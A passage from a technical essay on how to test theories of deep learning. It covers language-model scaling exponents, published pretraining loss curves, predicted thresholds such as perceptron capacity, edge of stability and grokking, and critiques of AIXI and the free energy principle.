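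The assumption that errors within the horizon shrink faster also needs evidence. Cagnetta and colleagues examined contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted exponent in every case. They had to estimate each limit by trying values in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that gave the straightest line. As the earlier example showed, an error of 0.01 can change an exponent a lot when the remaining loss is small. Setting the limit too high would make the decay look faster, which would bias the test in the theory's favor. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. In one artificial language, convolutional networks learned faster than the horizon argument predicts.

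The experiments also cover only short horizons, reaching a few tens of tokens (a few sentences' worth) even with the most data. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. If the TinyStories exponents held, extending the horizon from 30 to 100,000 tokens would take about 1.6 million times as much data. That is too far to extrapolate, particularly since β already changes at around 32 tokens in WikiText.

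### Exponents that do not depend on the text

A learning curve can follow a power law even when the data have no explicit power-law structure. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found this in models trained on artificial data such as random walks on graphs. A power-law curve alone is therefore weak evidence for the horizon theory, so the evidence has to come from the value of the exponent and from the collapse.

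Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents of current language models are the same for a wide range of data. These models use a function called the softmax to turn scores into probabilities. When a few next tokens are much more likely than the rest, the model has to produce very uneven probabilities, and the gradients that drive learning shrink as it approaches them. According to Liu and Gore, this makes the loss fall in proportion to training time raised to the power −1/3. They measure training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

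They add two loss terms that depend on the size of the model. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other, which adds a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. Its layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, which adds a loss proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, both grow as the cube root of N, so both loss terms fall as N^(−1/3).

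The exponent for data follows from the one for time because, in single-pass training, the model sees each token once, so more tokens mean more steps. The loss therefore also falls as D^(−1/3). The best use of a computing budget C is then to increase both N and D as C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

Liu and Gore compared these exponents with the losses of three families of models. Their formula agrees well with the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu's team reconstructed and with the Farseer data. They consider the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive because those models cover a small range of sizes.

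The tests are weaker than they look, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted the coefficients and the irreducible loss. For Pythia, they also fitted a separate final loss for each model. They report that fits with free exponents also work well, but a freely fitted exponent with a valid confidence interval is more informative because the interval could have excluded 1/3. They also left out models trained on too little data, which is legitimate for a theory of large, well-trained models, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how much data is enough.

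They also count both Chinchilla exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to 1/3. The 0.28 came from a fitting program that stopped too early, so its closeness to 1/3 is not evidence for their prediction. The 0.37 supports it, within the uncertainty of the fit.

The predictions lead to very different forecasts:

| Prediction | Exponent | Excess loss left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the excess |
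|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.185 | 65% | 42 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 0.141 | 72% | 136 times |
| Liu and Gore, any text | 0.333 | 46% | 8 times |

Part of this disagreement comes from the different training regimes. The first theory assumes that the amount of text is the only limit. In the second, the limit is the number of training steps, and Liu and Gore suggest that once developers have enough good data, they could lower the loss further by reusing it. Both theories could be right, since the amount of text may limit some training runs and the number of steps may limit others.

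The difference in regimes can't explain the whole gap between the exponents. A developer with a fixed set of D tokens could make only one pass, so data-limited training should do at least as well as single-pass training on the same text. If the single-pass excess fell as D^(−0.333) and the best achievable excess fell only as D^(−0.141), the single-pass curve would eventually drop below the best achievable one, which is impossible. If the single-pass excess started three times as large, the curves would cross after about a 300-fold increase in data. So one of the two exponents has to change at larger scales, unless the measurements are misleading.

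The two results could be compatible, because Liu and Gore subtract an irreducible loss and Cagnetta and colleagues do not. If 58% of the loss on WikiText were irreducible, an apparent exponent of 0.141 would correspond to an exponent of 1/3 for the remaining loss. For TinyStories, the irreducible share would need to be 44%. A larger irreducible loss also bends the curve more, so a careful fit over a wide range could test this explanation without training new models.

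### An experiment to separate them

The most direct experiment would change the statistics of the text and keep everything else the same. Cagnetta and colleagues note that researchers can already build artificial languages in which γ and β vary independently. An experimenter could make two languages with the same vocabulary and a β of 0.8, but with a γ of 0.8 in language A and 0.32 in language B. The horizon theory then predicts exponents of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, which fall on either side of 1/3.

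All the main runs would use the same large transformer, a single pass over the data, and a constant learning rate and batch size, so that training time is proportional to the amount of data. A third possibility is that both mechanisms operate and the slower one eventually dominates.

| Hypothesis | Exponent for A | Exponent for B |
|---|---|---|
| The text sets the exponent | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The exponent is fixed | 0.33 | 0.33 |
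| The slower mechanism dominates | 0.33 | 0.20 |

A thousandfold range of data should be enough to distinguish an exponent of 0.2 from one of 1/3, since language B would keep 25% of its excess loss in the first case and 10% in the second. The horizon would grow by a factor of 75, for example from 4 tokens to 300, so a context of a few thousand tokens would be long enough. The next-token probabilities would have to be uneven enough for Liu and Gore's argument to apply.

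With an artificial language, the experimenter can also calculate the irreducible loss from the rules that generate the language, which removes the largest source of error in measuring an exponent. Before training the models, the experimenter should still choose the fitting range and decide which results would count as failures.

The experimenter could then repeat the runs in the data-limited regime, training on each dataset until further passes stop helping. If the exponents for A and B are 0.5 and 0.2 there but both 1/3 in a single pass, each theory is right in its own regime. The experimenter could also keep the text fixed and increase only the number of passes. If extra passes over the same tokens reduced the loss as much as new tokens do, that would be evidence against the horizon theory, because rereading a text does not reduce the random error in its word counts.

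### A loss record plotted against the calendar

In November 2026 OpenAI published a rare record of real pretraining losses, given as the log-perplexity of its models before any further training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the usual next-token loss, measured with natural logarithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

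OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Aubard (2026) reports in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent unnamed model about 0.76. A score of 0.91 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 40% for the correct token, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 published scores. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, which takes four free parameters for about a dozen points, so the ratio of 7.1 must be much less certain than its two digits suggest.

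A power law in computing power or data doesn't predict any particular trend over time. That also depends on how fast developers increase those inputs. If the excess loss is proportional to C^(−α), then

yearly fall in loss ≈ α × (L − L₀) × (yearly growth in ln C).

If the excess loss is 0.4, Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/6 implies that the loss falls by 0.022 a year when computing power grows by 39% a year, and by 0.154 a year when it grows tenfold a year. A developer that sped up its investment this much would produce almost exactly METR's two slopes with no change in the scaling law.

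The record does contradict the stronger claim that a power law held while computing power grew at a steady rate and training methods stayed the same. Together, these assumptions predict a gradual slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same share of a shrinking excess. Progress accelerated instead, so at least one of the assumptions is false or something is wrong with the measurements, but the record doesn't show which.

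gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the most ordinary explanation is a delayed scale-up. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once in a model from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. This fits the observation in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw doesn't claim that the explanation is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. Better algorithms could have the same effect by lowering the coefficient A, which would reduce the loss at every budget without changing the exponent.

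Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without knowing how much computing power each model used. Even with those figures, the irreducible loss, L₀, would be a problem because it is unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among the difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. With an exponent of 1/6, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes three times the computing power if L₀ is zero, 15 times if it is 0.5, and about 170 times if it is 0.65. Almost any real increase in computing power would therefore be consistent with the law for some value of L₀.

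The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% for an equally good model. That would add almost 0.05 to a score of 0.91, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI admits.

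Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured 19 open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the three scores were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's unpublished models. Ivanov also estimated that, at a fixed pretraining loss, the models' general capabilities still improved about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. Pretraining loss therefore misses a large part of progress, because it doesn't reflect anything developers do to a model after pretraining.

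On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains. A ratio of slopes such as METR's 7.1 is a sensible measure of shape, because it stays the same if every score is multiplied by a constant or has a constant added to it. But a similar bend in both curves would not test a scaling law, because the two companies could have increased their computing at the same time.

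Raschka would like to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. OpenAI has those numbers and could fit a scaling law to the models up to GPT-5.2, correct for the tokenizer, and see whether the law predicts the losses of later models.

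## Testing a predicted threshold

Scaling laws predict gradual improvement, but some theories predict a threshold, a critical value of some quantity at which behaviour changes abruptly. A few combine the two. For example, Cagnetta and colleagues work out how much text a model needs before it can use connections at a given distance. By itself, the claim that something "suddenly changes" is almost impossible to refute, because nearly any rising curve has a steepest part. To be testable, a theory has to predict where the threshold lies, how the change sharpens as the system grows, and what the system does on each side.

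### Counting what a linear classifier can separate

A linear classifier with N inputs multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. There are 2^P ways to label P examples "yes" or "no". In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many of these labellings a linear classifier can reproduce exactly.

The calculation, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) goes through, adds the examples one at a time. The weights define a flat boundary between the two answers. If the boundary can pass through the new example without changing any of the old answers, a slight tilt gives the new example either label, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise only one label is possible. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one of the N dimensions, so the number of labellings that double is the count for N − 1 inputs:

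C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

The share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate, C(P, N)/2^P, equals the chance of fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When P = 2N there are 2N − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than N times. Because the coin is fair, the share is exactly one half for every N.

| Examples per input (P/N) | Share separable, N = 5 | Share separable, N = 50 |
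|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 77% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 27% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | 0.002% |

The two columns cross at two examples per input, and the drop is much steeper with 50 inputs. The width of the drop shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs, so a hundred times as many inputs make it ten times narrower. In the limit of infinite N, the drop becomes a step, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains.

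The exact count assumes that the examples are in general position, meaning that no N of them lie on one flat surface through the origin. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when this assumption fails. The collapse above the threshold doesn't need the assumption. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that for any set of at least (2 + ε)N points, with ε above zero, the share of labellings that are separable falls exponentially with N.

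The theorem is about all possible labellings, most of which look random. A classifier with 50 inputs that separates 150 real examples doesn't contradict it. If the labels were random, such a classifier could separate the examples in only about one in 50,000 samples, so its success is strong evidence that the real labels follow a pattern.

### A jump to perfect generalisation

Cover's threshold concerns fitting labels, but physicists also predicted a threshold for generalisation in the binary perceptron, a linear classifier whose weights are each +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" looks for weights that reproduce every label. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) puts the jump to perfect generalisation at 1.245 examples per weight. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural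 Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the labels below that value, and only the teacher's weights fit them above it.

A case with 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples shows why the error jumps to zero instead of falling gradually. A student with 10 wrong weights disagrees with the teacher on 6.4% of inputs, so its chance of matching all 1,000 labels is about 2 × 10^−29. There are about 3 × 10^23 such students, so the average number that match all the labels is 0.000006. A student with 250 wrong weights disagrees on a third of inputs, but there are so many such students that more than 10^66 match all the labels on average. The examples have therefore eliminated the nearly correct students while many poor ones remain, and when further examples eliminate those too, only the teacher is left.

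Near the threshold a few unusual samples dominate such averages, so physicists located it with the replica method, a powerful technique without a rigorous foundation. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a 1997 physics review, described the jump. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved the formula behind it in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). They calculated the threshold as 1.249 rather than 1.245, but did not rigorously bound their numerical error, so their proof does not establish the third decimal.

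An experimenter could still see this jump at more examples than predicted. The best efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues studied reaches perfect generalisation only above 1.493 examples per weight. With 1,000 weights, the jump would appear at about 1,490 examples, and the experimenter might reject the correct prediction that 1,249 contain enough information. The jump also depends on the weights being binary. When many weights are zero and the rest vary continuously, the error falls smoothly.

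### Jumps that come from the measure

A test score can also jump sharply when the model itself changes only gradually. Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If only a complete solution counts, the success rate is p^30. Raising p from 80% to 90% increases the success rate from 0.1% to 4%, and raising it to 99% increases the success rate to 74%. On a 100-question test, the model at 80% would probably score zero even though it gets most steps right.

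If the scoring rule is the whole explanation for the jump, shortening the task should move the jump to a smaller model. Half of all attempts at a 30-step task succeed when p reaches 97.7%, but a 10-step task requires only 93.3%.

The best-known dispute about such jumps began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. As *Emergence* (2025) recounts, they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond that size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness might be an artefact of the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, exact-match scores jump while the probability the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly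 over the same range of sizes.

Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even when the abilities are scored with continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats this as evidence that the scoring rule can't explain every jump. This finding is a fair answer to the strongest form of the mirage argument, but Du and colleagues found the critical loss by looking at the scores. A severe test would use the critical loss from one family of models to forecast when a differently trained family will acquire the ability.

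More recent work has made the word "emergent" look less useful. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that many papers apply it to any ability that nobody deliberately trained, a usage that involves no threshold. The same paper reports the argument that supposedly emergent abilities come from a predictable improvement in using examples in the prompt, together with training to follow instructions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likens discontinuities in miniature models to the new abilities of GPT-3, but abrupt curves that look alike can have different causes.

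A real jump in the loss can occur without an abrupt change in any one part of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments on attention heads that learn to continue repeated sequences. Many heads acquired the skill gradually and their contributions were mostly additive, yet the total effect was sharp.

Schaeffer's group was right that a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A jump caused by the scoring method still matters to anyone who needs all 30 steps done correctly. A developer whose safety threshold counts only completed tasks should track the accuracy of single steps for early warning.

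### The edge of stability

Training itself has a threshold that theory gives exactly. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges once λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. After 100 steps, x has shrunk almost to zero if the curvature is 190 (a factor of −0.9 per step) but has grown nearly 14,000-fold if it is 210 (a factor of −1.1). A network's loss surface has different curvatures in different directions, and the largest is called its sharpness.

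Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, ran the experiments in which networks hover at this limit instead of diverging. They used the full dataset for every training step and measured the sharpness during training. Once the sharpness rose to 2/η, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic predicts. In one run, the loss spiked after about 200 steps, then continued to fall unevenly. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300.

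Momentum provides a more severe test. It adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. At the threshold, x alternates between −1 and 1. After a step from −1 to 1, momentum pushes x a further 2β in the same direction, so the gradient has to supply −(2 + 2β) to bring it back to −1. The critical sharpness is therefore (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.01. For Nesterov's variant, which evaluates the gradient after the momentum push, the critical value is about 136 with the same settings. Cohen and colleagues tried both methods with several values of β, and each time the sharpness rose to the calculated value and levelled off. A general expectation that training becomes unstable at some point would not have been enough to predict that standard momentum raises the limit while Nesterov's variant lowers it.

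The sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and may never reach 2/η. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it typically drops at the end of training. With stochastic gradient descent, the method people use in practice, it doesn't settle at any fixed value.

A loss with two parameters, x and s, shows why training doesn't diverge when the curvature passes 2/η. The loss is L = sx²/2 − cs, where s is also the curvature in the x direction and c is a small positive constant. Each gradient descent step with step size η changes s by η(c − x²/2), so s rises while x is small. Once s passes 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude, and when x² exceeds 2c, s begins to fall. After s drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle can begin again. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) derived this cycle for general losses from their third-order terms.

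Real networks often have several directions at the limit at once, and their swings interact chaotically. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) therefore predicted only the average path. Its equation, the central flow, adds a push towards lower sharpness that is just strong enough to hold sharpness at 2/η. That condition was taken from observation, so the levelling-off doesn't count as a success of the theory. But the condition also determines the size of the swings and the average path of the weights, without any fitted parameters. Both predictions matched experiments closely, including one with a vision transformer in which the ordinary smooth approximation to gradient descent drifted away from the actual path.

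The derivation of the central flow is informal. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the flow as a limit in which the loss forms a very steep valley with a gentle slope along its floor. That argument isn't a rigorous proof either, and it assumes that the path stays within the stable region, which is false in some artificial cases. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the swings instead of averaging them away, so it reproduces the first overshoot, which the central flow misses. Once several directions reach the threshold, the measured sharpness settles slightly above 2/η, and Edge Flow gives a similar but smaller excess. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises, so the theory predicts the threshold but not when a network will reach it.

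### Grokking and the critical amount of data

Alethea Power and colleagues discovered a later and more surprising jump in accuracy, which they called grokking. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. The networks soon memorised the training sums but failed on new ones. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only long after training accuracy was perfect.

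*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that two mechanisms compete inside the network. One memorises and is learned quickly, while the other computes the answer and is learned slowly. Weight decay favours whichever gives confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising mechanism needs larger weights as examples are added, but the other does not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the network ends up computing the answer and below which it ends up memorising.

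The theory implies that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples, and that the critical dataset size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The second prediction follows because weight decay affects both mechanisms alike. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. This was a severe test because nobody had reported the reversal before and a dependence on weight decay would have been easy to see.

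Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that settle at partial accuracy when trained near the critical dataset size. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, but the theory allowed either result, so this adds little support for it. The theory gives no formula for the critical size, so they had to estimate it from experiments. Grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself favors small weights, as weight decay does, but this addition to the theory still has to produce a new prediction.

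In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the change sharpens with size. They varied p and the fraction of all sums used for training, with 50 random starts per setting, and measured how much the network's internal activity concentrates in a few patterns. As in Cover's table, curves for different sizes should cross at a true threshold and steepen around it. The curves did both, crossing at a training fraction of about 0.39 in a broad search and 0.42 in a finer one. Bi and colleagues also named results that would have counted against a transition, such as crossings that drift with p or fluctuations that stop growing.

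This is much better evidence than one steep curve, but no theory had predicted 0.39. The comparison that favoured a true transition tested it against only one simple formula for a gradual change, which is a weak alternative. The threshold may also partly reflect how long Bi and colleagues trained their networks, which was 40,000 steps. At p = 113, a fraction of 0.39 is about 5,000 sums, yet some of Varma's networks generalised from about 2,000 after millions of passes through the data.

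### Grokking and the critical size or time

Song and Ye (2026) found in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that grokking does not begin as soon as a network is large enough to memorise its training data, although that is a natural guess. Their transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising half of the table for p = 113 should take about 55,000 parameters. But networks with more than enough capacity often generalised without any delay.

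Song and Ye propose that grokking starts at the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. They timed memorisation on random labels and generalisation on the real task. Across ten primes, the sizes at which the two times were equal fell in almost the same order as the sizes at which grokking began, but they were typically 48% too high. This is only partly an advance prediction, because timing generalisation requires training networks on the same task.

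Their extrapolation is a better test. They fitted formulas to primes from 97 to 139 and calculated that above p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), no network of any size should grok consistently, meaning from all ten random starts. They found five exceptions above 168, all at p = 173, 181 or 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The predicted threshold was therefore only roughly right, though within the stated uncertainty. It is unusual to predict even roughly where grokking disappears.

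Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, instead predict how long grokking takes. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step, where λ is now its strength. If a network must shrink from the size it has after memorising to the smaller size it has after generalising, the delay should be proportional to

(1/ηλ) × ln(squared size after memorising / squared size after generalising).

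With ηλ = 0.001 and the measured ratios of 7.5 to 28.5, the formula gives a delay of 2,000 to 3,350 steps, times an unspecified constant. When Truong and colleagues increased the weight decay or the learning rate, the delay did shrink in proportion. In this form, however, the law can be applied only after grokking, because the second size in the ratio isn't known until the network has generalised. A version that forecasts the delay at memorisation has an average error of 34.6%, which is accurate enough for deciding how long to keep a run going. The derivation also requires a network width well above 2,000, while the experiments used 128. Truong and colleagues reply that the weights still shrank almost perfectly exponentially, which supports the formula but not the claim that they derived it from first principles.

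### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

In principle, one could calculate a critical data size using singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory covers models in which many parameter settings give the same function, such as neural networks. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. As ε decreases, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. For a loss of w², these parameters span a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. As *Patterning* (2026) explains, when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian inference favors the one with the smaller λ.

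In the theory, a solution's score with n examples is approximately nL + λ ln n, where L is its loss per example, and Bayesian inference favors the solution with the lower score. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 10 higher. The simple solution is favored until 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. Bayesian inference then switches abruptly to the complex one. This would be an advance prediction if someone could calculate L and λ for both solutions beforehand.

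Nobody has tested a predicted threshold for grokking in a realistic network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact coefficients for shallow networks with quadratic neurons. It also finds that coefficients measured during training correlate with how severe grokking is and track the start of generalisation, but this doesn't predict the change in advance. The formula describes how the preferred solution changes with more data, whereas grokking happens over time on fixed data, and gradient descent need not favour the same solution as Bayesian inference.

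Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the missing link to time using a law from chemistry that relates a reaction's rate to the height of an energy barrier. The experiments, on a grokking network and several toy models, recovered some known scaling laws but deviated from the theory elsewhere. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides only upper bounds on λ for three-layer networks. These bounds can't locate a switch, because its position depends on the difference between two coefficients, and upper bounds on both don't determine even the sign of that difference.

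## Judging a first-principles theory of intelligence

Theories of scaling exponents and thresholds each predict one measurable quantity. Some researchers are more ambitious and try to derive what intelligence is, or when it appears, from a general principle of computation, statistics or physics. They often mix definitions, theorems, hypotheses and predictions, so a reader should separate these as in the papaya example, count the choices each theory leaves open, and look for a result that would count against it.

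### AIXI and the choice of programming language

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

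Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(ν),

where V(ν) is the agent's expected total reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their example environments, a player guesses the number of heads in two coin tosses. Always guessing "one" wins half the time, and always guessing "two" wins a quarter of the time. A high score requires good results in many such games, and simple games count most.

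AIXI provably has the highest possible score, but the theorem is close to a restatement of the definitions, because AIXI maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses.

The weights depend on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "add two" predicts 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial that also fits the sequence predicts 58. In most languages "add two" is the shorter program, but in a language with that polynomial built in as a one-letter command, the polynomial would be shorter.

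For pure prediction, the choice of programming language hardly matters in the long run. A fixed-length translator can convert programs from one language to another, so changing the language adds only a constant to the bound on wrong predictions. But an agent's actions also determine what evidence it sees, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad language can then permanently harm the agent's performance.

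Their construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They add an environment that imitates AIXI's usual mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose this environment has 99% of the weight and the usual mixture has 1%. Deviating is then worth at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Experience never corrects this bias, because the added environment and the usual mixture make identical predictions until the agent deviates. The change of programming language that introduces the bias also looks minor, since programs for the original language need only seven extra bits in the new one.

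With such a language, AIXI might predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. Its score on the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. With a different language, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum.

An older theorem states that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has this property, so the theorem is as uninformative as a vacuous bound. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes the alternatives.

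A defender can object that these languages are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because the standard language must still be chosen, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Extra exploration is a better remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The agent BayesExp approaches the best possible average reward whatever the language, but it has to try actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

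Legg and Hutter rejected one way of discounting future rewards because they wanted a single definition of intelligence, without a free parameter. But the reference machine is also a free parameter, and a far more powerful one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses that motivates the weights.

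No observation can count against the measure until someone fixes the language. With a language fixed in advance, the measure would rank real agents, and it would fail if it ranked a program that can do almost nothing above one that succeeds at most tasks people care about. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the measure into a practical test is still not straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit.

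### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that organisms persist by staying within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37°C. According to his free energy principle, any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. The system needs a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states such as those of sense organs and muscles. Anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the outside from the system's internal states.

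Free energy measures how badly a belief q about hidden causes s fits an observation o:

F = Σ q(s) ln(q(s)/p(s, o)).

Suppose an animal's model gives rain a 30% chance, and gives drumming on the leaves an 80% chance if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. If the animal hears drumming and believes rain is 50% likely, its free energy is 1.35. Free energy reaches its minimum, 1.17, when the animal believes rain is 77% likely, which is the probability given by Bayes' rule. That minimum equals the surprise, −ln p(o), where o is the drumming, so an animal that lowers free energy also limits its surprise. It can lower free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting to change what it senses.

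The inequality between free energy and surprise is a theorem. Friston compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in mechanics and accepts that no experiment can falsify it. On this view, experiments can test only process models, such as the proposal that neurons pass on the errors in their predictions. The distinction is legitimate, but it means a successful process model is only weak evidence for the principle.

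The "dark room" objection shows how much freedom the free energy principle leaves the theorist. An animal that wants to avoid surprise should apparently sit in a dark, silent room forever. Friston's reply is that animals expect to eat and explore, so a dark room would surprise them. Because the principle doesn't specify these expectations, a theorist can describe almost any behaviour as minimising free energy. The theorist also has to choose the Markov blanket, the boundary between the system and its environment.

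In 2023, Takuya Isomura and colleagues tested a process model on rat neurons growing in a dish. They stimulated the neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals, fitted a model to the early responses and predicted how the connections would change later. The predictions agreed well with the data. Failed predictions would have counted against this model of these neurons, but Friston could have kept the principle.

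In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) challenged the theory's mathematics. They studied simple linear systems with noise and found that the conditions the theory requires hold only in a narrow range of cases. Those cases require a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual for living things.

They also found that a central step treats the movement of an average state as if it were the average movement of the states. Suppose a boundary state b drifts back towards zero at a rate equal to its value, while an internal state x moves towards b at a rate equal to the distance between them. With random noise in b, the average x for a given b settles at b/2. When b is 2, the average x is 1 and x is rising at an average rate of 1. But b is falling at a rate of 2, so b/2 is falling at a rate of 1, and the step treats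 these two opposite rates as equal.

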